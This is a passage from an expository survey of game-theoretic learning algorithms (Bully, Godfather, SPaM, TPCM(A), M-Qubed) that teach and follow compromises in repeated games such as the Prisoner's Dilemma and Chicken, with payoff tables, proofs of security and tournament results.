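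A proof shows that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, and the agent cares enough about the future, its long-run payoff will be at least what that hypothesis predicts. The proof assumes that an agent can always undo the effects of trying a false hypothesis, so it doesn't cover an associate that responds to one defection by defecting forever. Haggling agents would be especially likely to provoke such an associate because they begin by defecting. The claim that two haggling agents will usually reach an efficient compromise is still a conjecture, supported by informal arguments.

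With three players, demands can stop falling at the wrong point even when everybody follows the method. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie can each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If they ask for 3, 3 and 1, or for 1, 1 and 3, they all get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing, whatever Charlie asked for. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. All three start by asking for 3 and lower their demands at about the same speed. Alice and Bob soon reach 2, get what they asked for and stop. If Charlie had dropped to 1 while the other two were still asking for 3, Alice and Bob would each have got 3 and Charlie would have got 1.

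## Can one agent both teach others and follow them?

Satisficing agents reach compromises by trial and error. An agent needs a teaching strategy to offer a compromise deliberately and a following strategy to accept one. Most learning algorithms, including Q-learning and fictitious play, only follow.

Littman and Stone (2002), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, looked at what a program could gain by leading such learners. They became interested in the question because of the US government's auctions of radio licences. Bidders may not talk to each other, since that would be collusion, but some used their bids to threaten a rival with retaliation in one market if it competed in another. In a toy version, two bidders value each of two items at $4, and prices run from $1 to $3. If each bids for a different item, each makes $3. If both bid for both items, each expects $1. If one bids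 for both and the other for only one, the first makes $3.50 and the second $0.50, so the auction is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone wrote two leaders. The first, Bully, assumes that its associate will adapt to whatever it does. For each of its own actions it works out the associate's best response and what it would then earn itself. It picks the action with the highest result and plays it in every round:

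Bully's action = the action i that maximises own payoff from (i, the associate's best response to i)

The second, Godfather, picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than their maximin values. It plays its half of the pair in the first round and after every round in which the associate played the other half. After any other round, it punishes by playing the strategy that holds the associate to its maximin value or less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather is the same as tit-for-tat.

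The two leaders make very different demands in Chicken, a game named after two drivers who head straight for each other.

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 3.5 |
| **Go straight** | 3.5, 2 | 1, 1 |

A driver can guarantee itself at least 2, the maximin value, by always swerving. Bully goes straight because a follower's best response is then to swerve, which gives Bully 3.5 and the follower 2. The follower could have guaranteed itself that much, so this is not a compromise. If both swerve, each gets 3. Godfather offers this compromise by swerving unless the follower went straight in the previous round. Against Godfather, a follower that always goes straight gets 3.5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, and one that goes straight every second round averages 2.75. A follower that always swerves gets 3 every round, so swerving is best if it is patient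 enough.

The table gives the long-run payoffs in Chicken when these leaders meet each other or a patient follower.

| | Bully | Godfather | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bully** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3.5, 2 |
| **Godfather** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Littman and Stone reasoned that two Godfathers would both swerve and two Bullies would crash, but they did not run their leaders against each other. Against Bully, Godfather swerves once, gets no concession and goes straight from then on.

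Two Godfathers succeed in Chicken because they aim for the same deal. In the Battle of the Sexes, each could insist on the option it prefers. Because a Godfather cannot accept terms other than its own, each would then treat the other's proposal as a refusal and start punishing, even though either proposal would leave both better off than the punishment does.

### What a follower needs in order to accept

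A follower can accept tit-for-tat's offer only if it can connect its own move with the reply one round later. A Q-learner with no memory treats every round as the same situation, so its estimates for cooperating and defecting both include the same future term, γ times the best Q. This term cancels when the learner compares the two actions, however large γ is. The learner therefore compares only the immediate payoffs it has recently received, which usually favour defecting.

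A learner that remembers its own last move knows enough, because tit-for-tat is about to copy that move. Whether it then wants to cooperate depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose it cooperated in the last round, so tit-for-tat will cooperate now. Since tit-for-tat looks back only one round, the learner's best plan is one of these:

| Plan | Payoffs | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/(1 − γ) |
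| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 − γ²) |

Always cooperating is at least as good as always defecting when γ is 1/2 or more, the same condition as with an associate that never forgives. But tit-for-tat forgives, so defecting every second round can be more profitable than always cooperating. Multiplying the first and third totals by 1 − γ² shows that always cooperating is at least as good as defecting every second round when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, that is, when γ is at least 2/3. A follower with γ between 1/4 and 2/3 does best by defecting every second round, and one with γ below 1/4 does best by always defecting.

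Littman and Stone set γ to 0.9 and paired their leaders with two kinds of Q-learner, one without memory and one that remembered its own last move. Each pair played 30,000 rounds, and the learners chose at random in a tenth of them. The table shows payoffs averaged over the last 5,000 rounds of 100 runs. In the Assurance game, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In Littman and Stone's version of Chicken, a driver who swerves alone gets 1.5 instead of 2.

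| Game | Learner | Average with a copy of itself | Bully's average with it | Godfather's average with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | No memory | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Remembers last move | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Assurance | No memory | 1.43 | 2.85 | 1.39 |
| Assurance | Remembers last move | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Chicken | No memory | 2.45 | 3.38 | 2.85 |
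| Chicken | Remembers last move | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the pairing of Godfather and the learner with a memory reached steady cooperation. The learner without a memory sometimes cooperated with Godfather for a while. Bully does well in the Assurance game, where its best commitment is to cooperate. A follower's best response is also to cooperate, which it can learn without a memory.

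The 2.87 in Chicken surprised Littman and Stone because two followers had found the compromise with nobody to propose it. But the compromise was not stable. Both learners swerved for a while, then one tried going straight and profited until the other adapted. They went back to swerving and repeated the cycle every few dozen rounds.

### Doing both at once

Littman and Stone concluded that an agent facing an unknown associate should mix leading with following, but they left open how. Crandall and Goodrich (2005), in *Learning to Teach and Follow in Repeated Games*, took up the question and described the task as learning to "offer and accept profitable compromises". Their algorithm, SPaM (short for Social and Payoff Maximizing), gives each of its actions two scores. The following utility estimates how much the action will earn, and the teaching utility estimates how well it will induce the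 associate to play its part in a compromise. In each round SPaM then does the following:

1. It keeps the actions whose teaching utility is zero or more. If there are none, it keeps the one with the highest teaching utility.
2. With probability 0.9 it plays the action it has kept that has the highest following utility.
3. With probability 0.08 it ignores teaching and plays whichever action has the highest following utility, and with probability 0.02 it picks at random.

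The following utility comes from a variant of fictitious play that takes the last round's moves into account and looks one round further ahead. For the teaching utility, SPaM needs both players' payoff tables. It computes the Nash bargaining solution, which may be a cycle of several outcomes, and makes that its target. It then keeps a running account of each player's guilt, including its own. A player becomes guilty by profiting from a departure from the target while the other player is innocent:

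guilt = payoff received − average target payoff + a small amount ε

From then on, each payoff below the target average reduces the guilt by the shortfall. A player that keeps departing from the target cannot clear its guilt completely, however little it earns. But a player stays innocent if it departs from the target because the other player is guilty.

While the associate is innocent, the target action has a teaching utility of 1 and every other action has −1. Once the associate is guilty, the teaching utility measures how well an action punishes:

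teaching utility = associate's target payoff − what the associate is likely to get if SPaM plays the action − punishment required

The required punishment equals the associate's guilt, capped at the difference between the associate's target payoff and its maximin value. If several actions punish enough, SPaM plays the one that reduces its own payoff least, whereas Godfather ignores how punishing affects its own payoff.

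This bookkeeping can stop a feud. Suppose two SPaM agents are cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the first defects by mistake.

| Round | Actions | Payoffs | First agent's guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 5 − 3 + ε = 2 + ε |
| 2 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2 + ε + 0 − 3, below zero |
| 3 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | None |

The first agent does not retaliate for round 2, because by the same rules it was guilty and the other agent was entitled to defect. Two tit-for-tat players would have kept exploiting each other in turn. Defecting also left the first agent worse off, since it earned 5 over two rounds instead of 6.

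Crandall and Goodrich tested SPaM in three games with copies of itself, with the fictitious-play variant, and with WoLF-PHC, a learner that shifts gradually towards actions with higher payoffs, and faster when it is losing. One time in twenty, the opposite of a player's intended action took effect. Over 50 trials of each pairing, SPaM averaged nearly 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with every associate, and nearly 4 in a version of Chicken in which mutual swerving gives each player 4. It earned more than either of the other algorithms did with the same associates.

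Teaching was harder in the third game. Its target gives the row player 3 and the column player 2, but the column player can get 3 by departing from it. One round of punishment lowers the column player's payoff from 2 to 1, which only cancels the gain, so SPaM often has to punish for two rounds. The other learners remember only one round and cannot connect the second punishment with what they did. SPaM still outperformed them, but it could have done better with associates that had longer memories.

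### Whose terms does SPaM accept?

These results are mostly evidence about offering compromises. The fictitious-play variant and WoLF-PHC never propose anything, and a copy of SPaM proposes the same compromise SPaM would. In a game with two actions, following has little influence on what SPaM does, because as long as the associate is innocent, only the target action passes the first step, and the following utility has just one action to choose from.

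SPaM can at least coordinate with an associate that shares its target, because it waits for each outcome in its cycle to occur before moving on to the next. In the Battle of the Sexes, an associate that alternates but starts with the other option causes one mismatch. The associate gains nothing from it and so incurs no guilt, and the two coordinate from the second round on. GPT-4 failed with this kind of associate, and so does a satisficing agent.

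SPaM punishes an associate that proposes different terms if the associate earns more than its target payoff while departing from the target. It does so even when accepting the proposal would give SPaM a higher payoff than punishing does. Crandall and Goodrich acknowledged that SPaM cannot learn to accept a compromise that differs from its own target.

They also reported that SPaM does poorly with associates that never change. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives both players 0 and swerving guarantees 2. If a program always goes straight, it never clears its guilt, so SPaM keeps punishing it and crashes in about nine rounds out of ten. Crandall and Goodrich considered having SPaM follow more often when teaching fails, but found no good way to do this without also giving up on associates that learn slowly.

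### Trials with people

The only detailed results with human associates come from a forerunner of this algorithm. *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2004) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma played on a grid. Two players start in opposite corners, and each tries to reach the other's corner in as few steps as possible. A wall with four gates separates them, and the shortest route is through gate 1. If neither player tries gate 1, each earns 24. If only one does, three gates close behind it, so it earns 30 and the other earns 8. If both try, gates 1 and 2 close on both and each earns 15. The players can see each other move, so each shows something of its intentions before the round is decided.

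This version of SPaM used a "social utility" in place of guilt. It gave credit to moves that made cooperating more profitable for the associate or defecting less so. A cooperating associate earns 24 or 8, depending on what SPaM does, which is 16 on average. A defecting one earns 30 or 15, on average 22.5. Each outcome counts by how far it departs from these averages:

| SPaM's action | Associate cooperates | Associate defects |
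|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 24 − 16 = +8 | 22.5 − 30 = −7.5 |
| Defect | 8 − 16 = −8 | 22.5 − 15 = +7.5 |

SPaM weighted these numbers by how often each step on the grid had led to each outcome. A step scored well if it tended to lead to cooperation with a cooperator or retaliation against a defector.

The next table shows how long pairs took to settle, meaning that both players made the same choices in 17 of 20 rounds. The second kind of fictitious play scored each action by its average payoff over the current round and the next.

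| Pair | Rounds to settle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPaM and SPaM | 84 | Cooperation |
| SPaM and fictitious play | 731 | Cooperation |
| SPaM and two-round fictitious play | 965 | Cooperation |
| Two fictitious players | 261 | Defection |
| Person and SPaM | 84 | Cooperation |
| Person and fictitious play | 206 | Cooperation or other outcomes |
| Person and two-round fictitious play | 134 | Cooperation, or the person defecting every second round |

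Everyone who played with SPaM ended up cooperating, whether they tried to teach it or simply learned from it. People who played with ordinary fictitious play had to do the teaching themselves, and many became frustrated. Those who failed typically gave up after 200 or 300 rounds, whereas SPaM needed 731 rounds to teach the same associate.

Two-round fictitious play was easier to teach but accepted bad terms, because a follower that accepts anything better than no agreement lets its associate set them. Some people found that they could defect every second round while it kept cooperating. It then averaged (8 + 24)/2 = 16, just above the 15 from mutual defection, while the person averaged 27.

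Crandall and Goodrich called their human players informal test subjects and did not say how many there were. They had also designed the social utility specifically for this game. In the 2005 paper, they reported only that preliminary results with people in matrix games were good, and gave no numbers.

### Teaching first and following if it fails

Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham took a simpler approach with Manipulator, an algorithm that plays the two roles one after the other. According to Crandall and Goodrich, it begins with Godfather or Bully, checks after a fixed number of rounds whether the associate is responding, and switches to a following strategy if the associate is not. The design grew out of requirements that Powers and Shoham (2004) had set for learners in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. A learner should earn about as much as a best response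 would against a chosen class of associates, and at least about its maximin value against all others.

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, developed the idea into TPCM(A), which also looks for copies of itself. It works in stages:

1. It plays a version of Godfather that asks for the outcome best for itself among those that give the associate at least its maximin value.
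2. It plays one fixed action for a while and then another, so that copies can recognise each other.
3. If the associate is a copy, the two agree on an efficient outcome. If the associate's behaviour depends only on the last k rounds, the agent learns the best response to it.
4. With any other associate, the agent looks back at the first stage. If teaching worked, it returns to Godfather. If not, it plays the best response to what it has observed. It falls back on its maximin strategy if its average payoff drops too low.

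TPCM(A) can accept a wider range of terms than SPaM. An associate that enforces a deal by a fixed rule with a short memory belongs in stage 3, even if TPCM(A) would have chosen a different deal. If the associate plays tit-for-tat, TPCM(A) learns to cooperate. But it has to observe how the associate behaves after every possible history of k rounds. If each agent has two actions, there are 4 histories of one round, 16 of two and 1,024 of five. Powers and colleagues used k = 1 in their main tests because k = 2 improved results only slightly and took much longer to train.

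They ran two-player tests on many types of game for 200,000 rounds and scored the last 20,000. TPCM(A) earned more than the other algorithms in nearly every type of game. Its largest gains over PCM(A), the same algorithm without the teaching stage, came with associates outside the class it was designed for. In 2010, *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* still described PCM(A) as the only known algorithm that met all the requirements with such short-memory associates in arbitrary repeated games.

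An agent that teaches first can lose the chance to accept an offer its associate has already made. If the associate cooperates only until the agent first defects, and then defects forever, it will have stopped cooperating before the agent starts to follow. Powers and colleagues compare this associate with one that cooperates only until the agent first cooperates. No agent can do its best with both, because its first move ruins its chances with one of them. Powers and colleagues therefore require only that an agent do as well as it still can after an initial period of experiment. Later algorithms such as S++ choose among teaching and following strategies by how well each performs, so they can return to a role they have abandoned.

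### A criterion for taking turns at leading

An agent that teaches first can fail against a copy of itself, because both teach and then both follow. *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following* (Knobbout and Vreeswijk, 2011) gives conditions for combining the two roles successfully. The agent starts with a teaching strategy and switches to a following strategy if it doesn't earn close to what it should with a teachable associate. The teaching strategy must be able to teach the following strategy, which must in turn be able to learn from it. Teaching must also guarantee at least as high a payoff as following. If one copy then stays a teacher and the other becomes a follower, each ends up playing a best response to the other.

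Their own algorithm teaches with a version of Bully and follows with AWESOME, a method that plays its part of an equilibrium until it sees evidence that the others are not playing theirs, then adapts to them. They chose Bully because it repeats a single action, which is easy to learn. Fictitious play, no-regret learners and many other methods eventually find the best response to it. They also objected that SPaM's guilt makes the agent's behaviour complex and hard for an associate to predict.

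Such a simple lesson cannot teach the compromise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the associate has to learn that the teacher's cooperation depends on its own. Bully's action in this game is to defect, for an expected payoff of 1. When Knobbout and Vreeswijk's algorithm plays tit-for-tat, it defects and gets about 1 per round, which meets its criterion for successful teaching. It therefore never switches to following and never discovers tit-for-tat's offer of mutual cooperation, which is worth 3 per round. Two copies of the algorithm defect against each other forever for the same reason.

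In Chicken, when two copies differ in patience, the more patient one gets 3.5 and the other gets 2. Two equally patient copies switch to AWESOME together and settle on an equilibrium of the single round, which rules out mutual swerving because it is not an equilibrium. The criterion itself also allows Godfather as the teaching strategy. Knobbout and Vreeswijk pointed out that teaching is impossible in some games, for example when the associate earns the same whatever happens.

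### Why following alone invites exploitation

Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, gives a reason against having an agent follow everyone and leave the offers to others, even though teaching causes so many clashes. He considered learners that see everyone's actions but know only their own payoffs. In one of his examples, based on two firms that choose how much to produce, the payoffs are as follows, with Rowena's first.

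| | Colin produces little | Colin produces a medium amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena produces a medium amount** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Rowena produces a lot** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Rowena always earns more by producing a medium amount, and the only equilibrium of a single round gives each player 13. But suppose she produces a lot in every round. For all Colin knows, her costs make this her best choice. If he is a learner that finds the equilibrium in every game, he has to respond by producing little, because that is his equilibrium choice in the game where she has those costs. Rowena then gets 15 instead of 13, and Colin gets 7, his maximin value.

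Schipper proved that this is a general problem. If a learner of this kind reaches equilibrium in every game that has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, an associate can earn at least what Bully would earn from a perfect follower. Averaged over all such games, this is strictly more than the associate would earn by using the same method as the learner. A player therefore has a reason not to use such a method when the other player does. The result holds even for games with two players and two actions each. Exceptions include games in which one outcome is better for both players than every other.

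Schipper describes an experiment in which people played a similar production game against a computer that always chose the best response to their last move. One participant worked out a cycle of four quantities that earned more than repeating a single quantity, as Bully does. Opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to steer how another agent learns, builds on the same opportunity to profit by influencing the other player's moves.

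Rowena and Colin could also compromise, with her producing a medium amount and him producing little. She would get 16 instead of the 15 she gets by exploiting him, and he would get 12 instead of 7. To bring this about, Colin would have to produce little only while she produces a medium amount, and produce more whenever she produces a lot. Each such punishment lowers his payoff from 7 to 6 and hers from 15 to 9. A pure follower will not punish her, because producing little is always the better response when she produces a lot. An agent meant to accept good terms therefore needs some ability to teach, if only to make bad terms unprofitable for the associate that proposes them.

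Schipper's result does not cover SPaM or TPCM(A), which know both players' payoffs, but they still have to decide how long to hold out. Littman and Stone noted that an agent can gain by convincing a leader that it cannot learn, since threats would then have no effect on it. In Chicken, each player gains by starting to learn later than the other. Powers and colleagues added that if an agent guarantees itself its maximin value in Chicken with every possible associate, it cannot keep crashing into one that never swerves. An associate that knows this can go straight in every round and wait for the agent to swerve.

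## Can an agent stay open to compromise without being exploited?

An agent takes a risk when it accepts an unfamiliar associate's offer, because it must do its part before it knows whether the associate will do the same. If the associate keeps acting selfishly, the agent loses. M-Qubed, which Crandall and Goodrich introduced in 2005 and revised in 2011, takes this risk repeatedly but limits the total loss. It observes everyone's actions but only its own payoffs, so unlike SPaM, it cannot compute a fair deal in advance.

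### Three biases

M-Qubed combines a bias towards the best response with optimism and caution. The best-response part is a form of Q-learning in which the situation is the pair of actions from the last round. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four such situations with two actions in each, so the agent keeps eight estimates. It updates them as a Q-learner does, with one change, borrowed from a method called Sarsa. A Q-learner values the next situation at its best estimate there. M-Qubed uses the average over what it will actually do:

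value of next situation = sum over own actions of (probability of playing the action × its Q)

If the estimates for two actions are 50 and 30 and the agent is about to choose between them at random, a Q-learner uses 50 as its estimate of future payoff, while M-Qubed uses the average, 40. M-Qubed sometimes has to randomise to protect itself, and a Q-learner doing the same would overestimate its future payoff.

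M-Qubed is optimistic because it starts every estimate at the highest total it could earn, which is its best single payoff received in every round forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, a payoff of x in every round is worth x/(1 − 0.95), or 20x. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, all eight estimates therefore start at 100. Steady mutual cooperation is worth 60, taking turns at exploiting each other is worth about 50, and mutual defection is worth 20.

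With the 2005 learning rate of 0.1, the first update leaves an estimate at 100 if the agent has just exploited its associate. The estimate falls to 99.8 after mutual cooperation, to 99.6 after mutual defection and to 99.5 if the associate exploited the agent. If the associate does not tolerate exploitation for long, all the estimates fall, but the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation can stop at 60. The agent tries actions whose estimates are still above 60, which lowers those estimates further. Steady cooperation may end up with the highest estimate.

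M-Qubed's estimates work like the aspiration level of a satisficing agent, except that it has a separate estimate for each action in each situation, which lets it learn to take turns. If the estimates started at 0, the learner could settle for mutual defection at once, as a satisficing agent with a low aspiration can. M-Qubed searches for longer. Even if every round paid only 1 and all eight estimates fell together, each would need about 138 updates to fall from 100 to 60, so two agents have over 1,000 rounds to find mutual cooperation before they could settle for anything worse.

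M-Qubed also explores at random, but only if it has not recently visited the situation with the highest estimate. Once play keeps returning there, the agent stops exploring, which avoids the random defections that can end an established compromise.

### Two rules for when to be cautious

The 2005 version has two rules for deciding when to stop following its estimates and play its maximin strategy, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect:

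- The estimate rule compares the best estimate in the current situation with the maximin value received forever, here 20. If the estimate is higher, the agent plays the action it belongs to. Otherwise it plays its maximin strategy.
- The record rule makes the same choice by comparing the agent's average payoff so far with its maximin value, here 1.

The estimate rule keeps the agent open to compromise, but the estimates can be too high when the associate is changing, and a clever associate can profit from that. The record rule relies on actual payoffs, which makes it safer but slow. An agent that has averaged 3 for 10,000 rounds could get nothing for another 20,000 before its average fell to 1. If an agent averaged 0.8 in its first 1,000 rounds and then gets 1 from mutual defection, its average will always stay below 1, so it will never cooperate again.

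M-Qubed therefore picks one of the two rules at random in each round and learns how much weight to give each. It keeps a score that starts at 0 and changes by a small multiple, λ, of the amount by which the payoff exceeds the maximin value:

after a round under the estimate rule: new score = old score − λ × (payoff − maximin value)

after a round under the record rule: new score = old score + λ × (payoff − maximin value)

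The agent uses the record rule with a probability equal to the score, limited to the range 0 to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, λ is 0.0002, so the agent has to lose 5,000 points under the estimate rule before the score rises from 0 to 1.

### A proof of security

Crandall and Goodrich proved that M-Qubed has the security property in every repeated matrix game, whatever its associates do. The proof allows for a "seer", an associate that knows the probabilities with which M-Qubed will choose each action, though not the choice itself. Count the loss in a round as the maximin value minus the payoff. There are three cases:

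1. The score stays at or below 0. M-Qubed then uses only the estimate rule, and every loss raises the score in proportion. Since the score cannot rise past 0, the total loss is limited.
2. The score stays at or above 1. M-Qubed uses only the record rule, and losses lower the score. It cannot fall below 1, so the total loss is again limited.
3. The score is between 0 and 1. If M-Qubed's average is below the maximin value, the record rule makes it play its maximin strategy, and it expects no loss. It can expect to lose only under the estimate rule, and those losses push the score towards the record rule.

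If the total loss is limited, the average loss per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. An associate might still push the score across 0 or 1 repeatedly and take a little from the agent each time. The last step of the proof is an argument that such crossings become increasingly rare.

A simulation of Matching Pennies, a purely competitive game, illustrated why M-Qubed needs both rules. The seer exploited a Q-learner indefinitely and still made some gains against a version of M-Qubed that had only the estimate rule. The full algorithm learned to randomise and then lost nothing further.

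### The 2005 version with copies and with strangers

Crandall and Goodrich compared M-Qubed with three other learners in self-play, averaging the results over 50 trials of each game. Two were Q-learners, one that stopped exploring and one that kept acting at random in a tenth of the rounds. The third was WoLF-PHC. One of the games was the Stag Hunt, in which the best joint outcome takes trust. If both players take a risky action, each gets 4, but a player who takes the risk alone gets −5 and the other gets 3. If both play safe, each gets 2. The Tricky Game is the one in which SPaM often had to punish for two rounds.

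| Game | Efficient compromise or joint outcome | Two copies of M-Qubed | Other learners with their own copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate, 3 each | Reached it | Earned less; WoLF-PHC generally defected |
| Chicken | Both swerve, 3 each | Reached it | Earned less |
| Stag Hunt | Both take the risk, 4 each | Reached it | Typically played safe |
| Shapley's game | They take turns winning, 1/2 each | Reached it | Earned slightly less; most never settled |
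| Tricky Game | Row player gets 3, column player 2 | Earned the most overall | A Q-learner did slightly better as column player |

The Q-learner that stopped exploring generally did better than the one that continued, which supports M-Qubed's rule for ending its own experiments.

An average may not show how the two copies shared their gains. *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall, 2005), a fuller account of the same version, reports that 48 of the 50 Prisoner's Dilemma trials ended in mutual cooperation. In one of the other two, the agents took turns exploiting each other and averaged 2.5 each. In the other, one agent always cooperated and averaged 1.5, while its copy defected every second round and averaged 4. M-Qubed can therefore settle on very unequal terms even with a copy of itself. When Crandall gave the two copies different learning rates, the slower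 learner sometimes earned significantly more, much as a satisficing agent profits if its associate's aspirations fall first.

M-Qubed also failed to find a compromise in a game in which a player gets 1 if it demands and the other yields, and 0 otherwise. Two copies playing each other could have averaged 0.5 each by taking turns. In most trials, one learned to always demand and averaged about 0.5, while the other ended up choosing at random and got about 0. When Crandall let them remember two or three rounds instead of one, they usually learned to alternate.

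According to Crandall, M-Qubed learns to cooperate steadily with tit-for-tat, so it can accept an offer of cooperation without knowing the associate's payoffs. With tit-for-two-tats, which punishes only after two defections in a row, it learns to defect every second round, earning an average of 4 while the associate gets 1.5. The search that finds a compromise can therefore also find ways to exploit a lenient associate.

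M-Qubed did less well with associates that were also learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it earned more than its maximin value in most trials with each of the three other learners, but with each of them it sometimes failed to reach mutual cooperation. In the Stag Hunt it ended up playing safe in nearly all trials. None of these learners makes deliberate offers, so M-Qubed was largely failing to influence them. Crandall and Goodrich conceded that more intelligent agents can bully M-Qubed.

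### A loss budget

The 2011 version keeps the best-response and optimistic parts but replaces the record rule and the score with a budget for losses. It adds up how far M-Qubed's payoffs to date fall short of its maximin value and compares this with a fixed tolerance. M-Qubed follows the estimate rule with one probability and a new cautious rule with the rest:

probability of the cautious rule = (accumulated loss / tolerance)¹⁰

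The cautious rule lets the agent follow its estimates until its loss reaches the tolerance. From then on, M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy in every round. Because of the tenth power, the probability of using the cautious rule is close to zero at first. It is 0.001 when the loss reaches half the tolerance and 0.35 at nine-tenths.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the budget is a generous 200 to 400. The maximin value is 0.2, so an associate would have to exploit M-Qubed in 1,000 to 2,000 rounds to use it up. Crandall and Goodrich set the learning rate so that the agent's estimates should fall to the maximin value at about the time the budget runs out. This gives the agent time to look for a compromise before it becomes permanently cautious.

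The new proof of security is much shorter. Either the accumulated loss never reaches the tolerance, or it does and M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy ever after, with no further expected loss. So after t rounds:

expected average payoff ≥ maximin value − (tolerance + maximin value)/t

With a tolerance of 400 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's average payoff can be at most 0.0013 below its maximin value after 300,000 rounds. After 2,000 rounds the shortfall can be 0.2, which is the whole maximin value, so the guarantee gives no protection in a short relationship.

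The budget also limits what M-Qubed can accept. If an associate exploits M-Qubed for a long time and starts to cooperate only after the budget has run out, M-Qubed will defect in every remaining round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and miss any later offer. The 2005 version can return to the estimate rule, though its security is harder to prove.

### Tournaments among 17 algorithms

In self-play, the 2011 version scored close to 1 on the level of compromise in nine of ten selected games. The exception was again the game of demanding and yielding, and a longer memory fixed the problem, as before. Crandall and Goodrich then entered M-Qubed in tournaments with 16 other algorithms, including fictitious play, no-regret learners, the satisficing agent and Sarsa with random starting values. None of these algorithms used information about other players' payoffs. Each algorithm played against itself and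 every other algorithm for 300,000 rounds per game, and the researchers repeated each tournament 50 times.

M-Qubed had the highest average payoff over twelve selected games, 0.616, compared with 0.600 for second-place Sarsa. Against 13 of the 16 other algorithms, it also earned more than that algorithm earned against a copy of itself. The table shows M-Qubed's results in six of the games. The maximin values and bargaining payoffs follow from the games' payoff tables. Battle of the Sexes here is the paper's Coordination Game, in which a match gives one player a payoff of 1 and the other 0.5.

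| Game | Maximin value | Nash bargaining payoff | M-Qubed's average (rank) | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.301 (1st) | 0.301, M-Qubed |
| Shapley's game | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.551 (1st) | 0.551, M-Qubed |
| Stag Hunt | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.620 (3rd) | 0.679, satisficing |
| Chicken | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.763 (8th) | 0.920, satisficing |
| Demanding and yielding | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.163 (9th) | 0.447, fictitious play |
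| Battle of the Sexes | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.666 (11th) | 0.938, fictitious play |

M-Qubed won the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with an average payoff only a quarter of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Most of the algorithms it played against would not cooperate, and no other algorithm did better against them. In the Battle of the Sexes, M-Qubed got four-fifths of the way from its maximin value to its bargaining payoff but came eleventh. The winners kept choosing the option they preferred until others gave in. Crandall and Goodrich noted that M-Qubed did worst in games like this one, where players gain by bullying.

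The researchers also ran evolutionary tournaments, which matter more for an agent that will mostly meet other successful agents. All 17 algorithms began with equal shares of a population, and in each generation an algorithm's share grew or shrank according to its average payoff. After 1,000 generations, M-Qubed had the largest average share across the twelve games, at 34.2 per cent, followed by the satisficing agent at 24.5 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the satisficing agent had 98.6 per cent and M-Qubed 1.4 per cent, even though M-Qubed had led the round-robin.

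M-Qubed did best in randomly generated games of conflicting interest with two to five actions. It earned 0.828 on average, ahead of 0.805 for the runner-up, and soon took over the whole population. It also had the highest average in random purely competitive games, but there its share of the population rose and then fell to zero. It could exploit weak algorithms at first, but after they died out it mostly played strong ones, and it used up part of its loss budget looking for a compromise that did not exist. The budget grows with the number of actions, from at most 400 with two actions to as much as 6,250 with five, and M-Qubed kept a larger share of the population in two-action games. Setting a small budget could avoid these losses when the game is known to be competitive.

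Crandall and Goodrich removed M-Qubed's biases one at a time to see which mattered. Without optimism, its average population share would have been close to zero in random games of common or conflicting interest. Without the maximin strategy, its share in competitive games fell by about half, but its other results changed little. The seer could exploit the version without maximin indefinitely, but ordinary learners often could not. The maximin strategy therefore protected M-Qubed mainly from an associate cleverer than any in the tournament.

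No algorithm in these tournaments was a deliberate bully, because Bully has to know its associate's payoffs. *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games* (Bouzy and Métivier, 2010) tested the 2005 version of M-Qubed against 11 other players, including Bully, in random games with three actions per player. Bouzy and Métivier repeatedly eliminated the player with the lowest total and subtracted what the others had earned against it. M-Qubed was the last player left, and Bully came seventh. M-Qubed also came second in purely cooperative games and in purely competitive games. These totals don't show how M-Qubed did against Bully, and random games may not often reward bullying the way Chicken does.

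Bouzy and Métivier also found that M-Qubed ranked low in games with five or more actions, even after a million rounds. It has to estimate 27 values with three actions, 125 with five, and 27,000 with 30. An associate that offers a compromise in a large game may have to wait a very long time for M-Qubed to respond.

### Is a poor deal exploitation?

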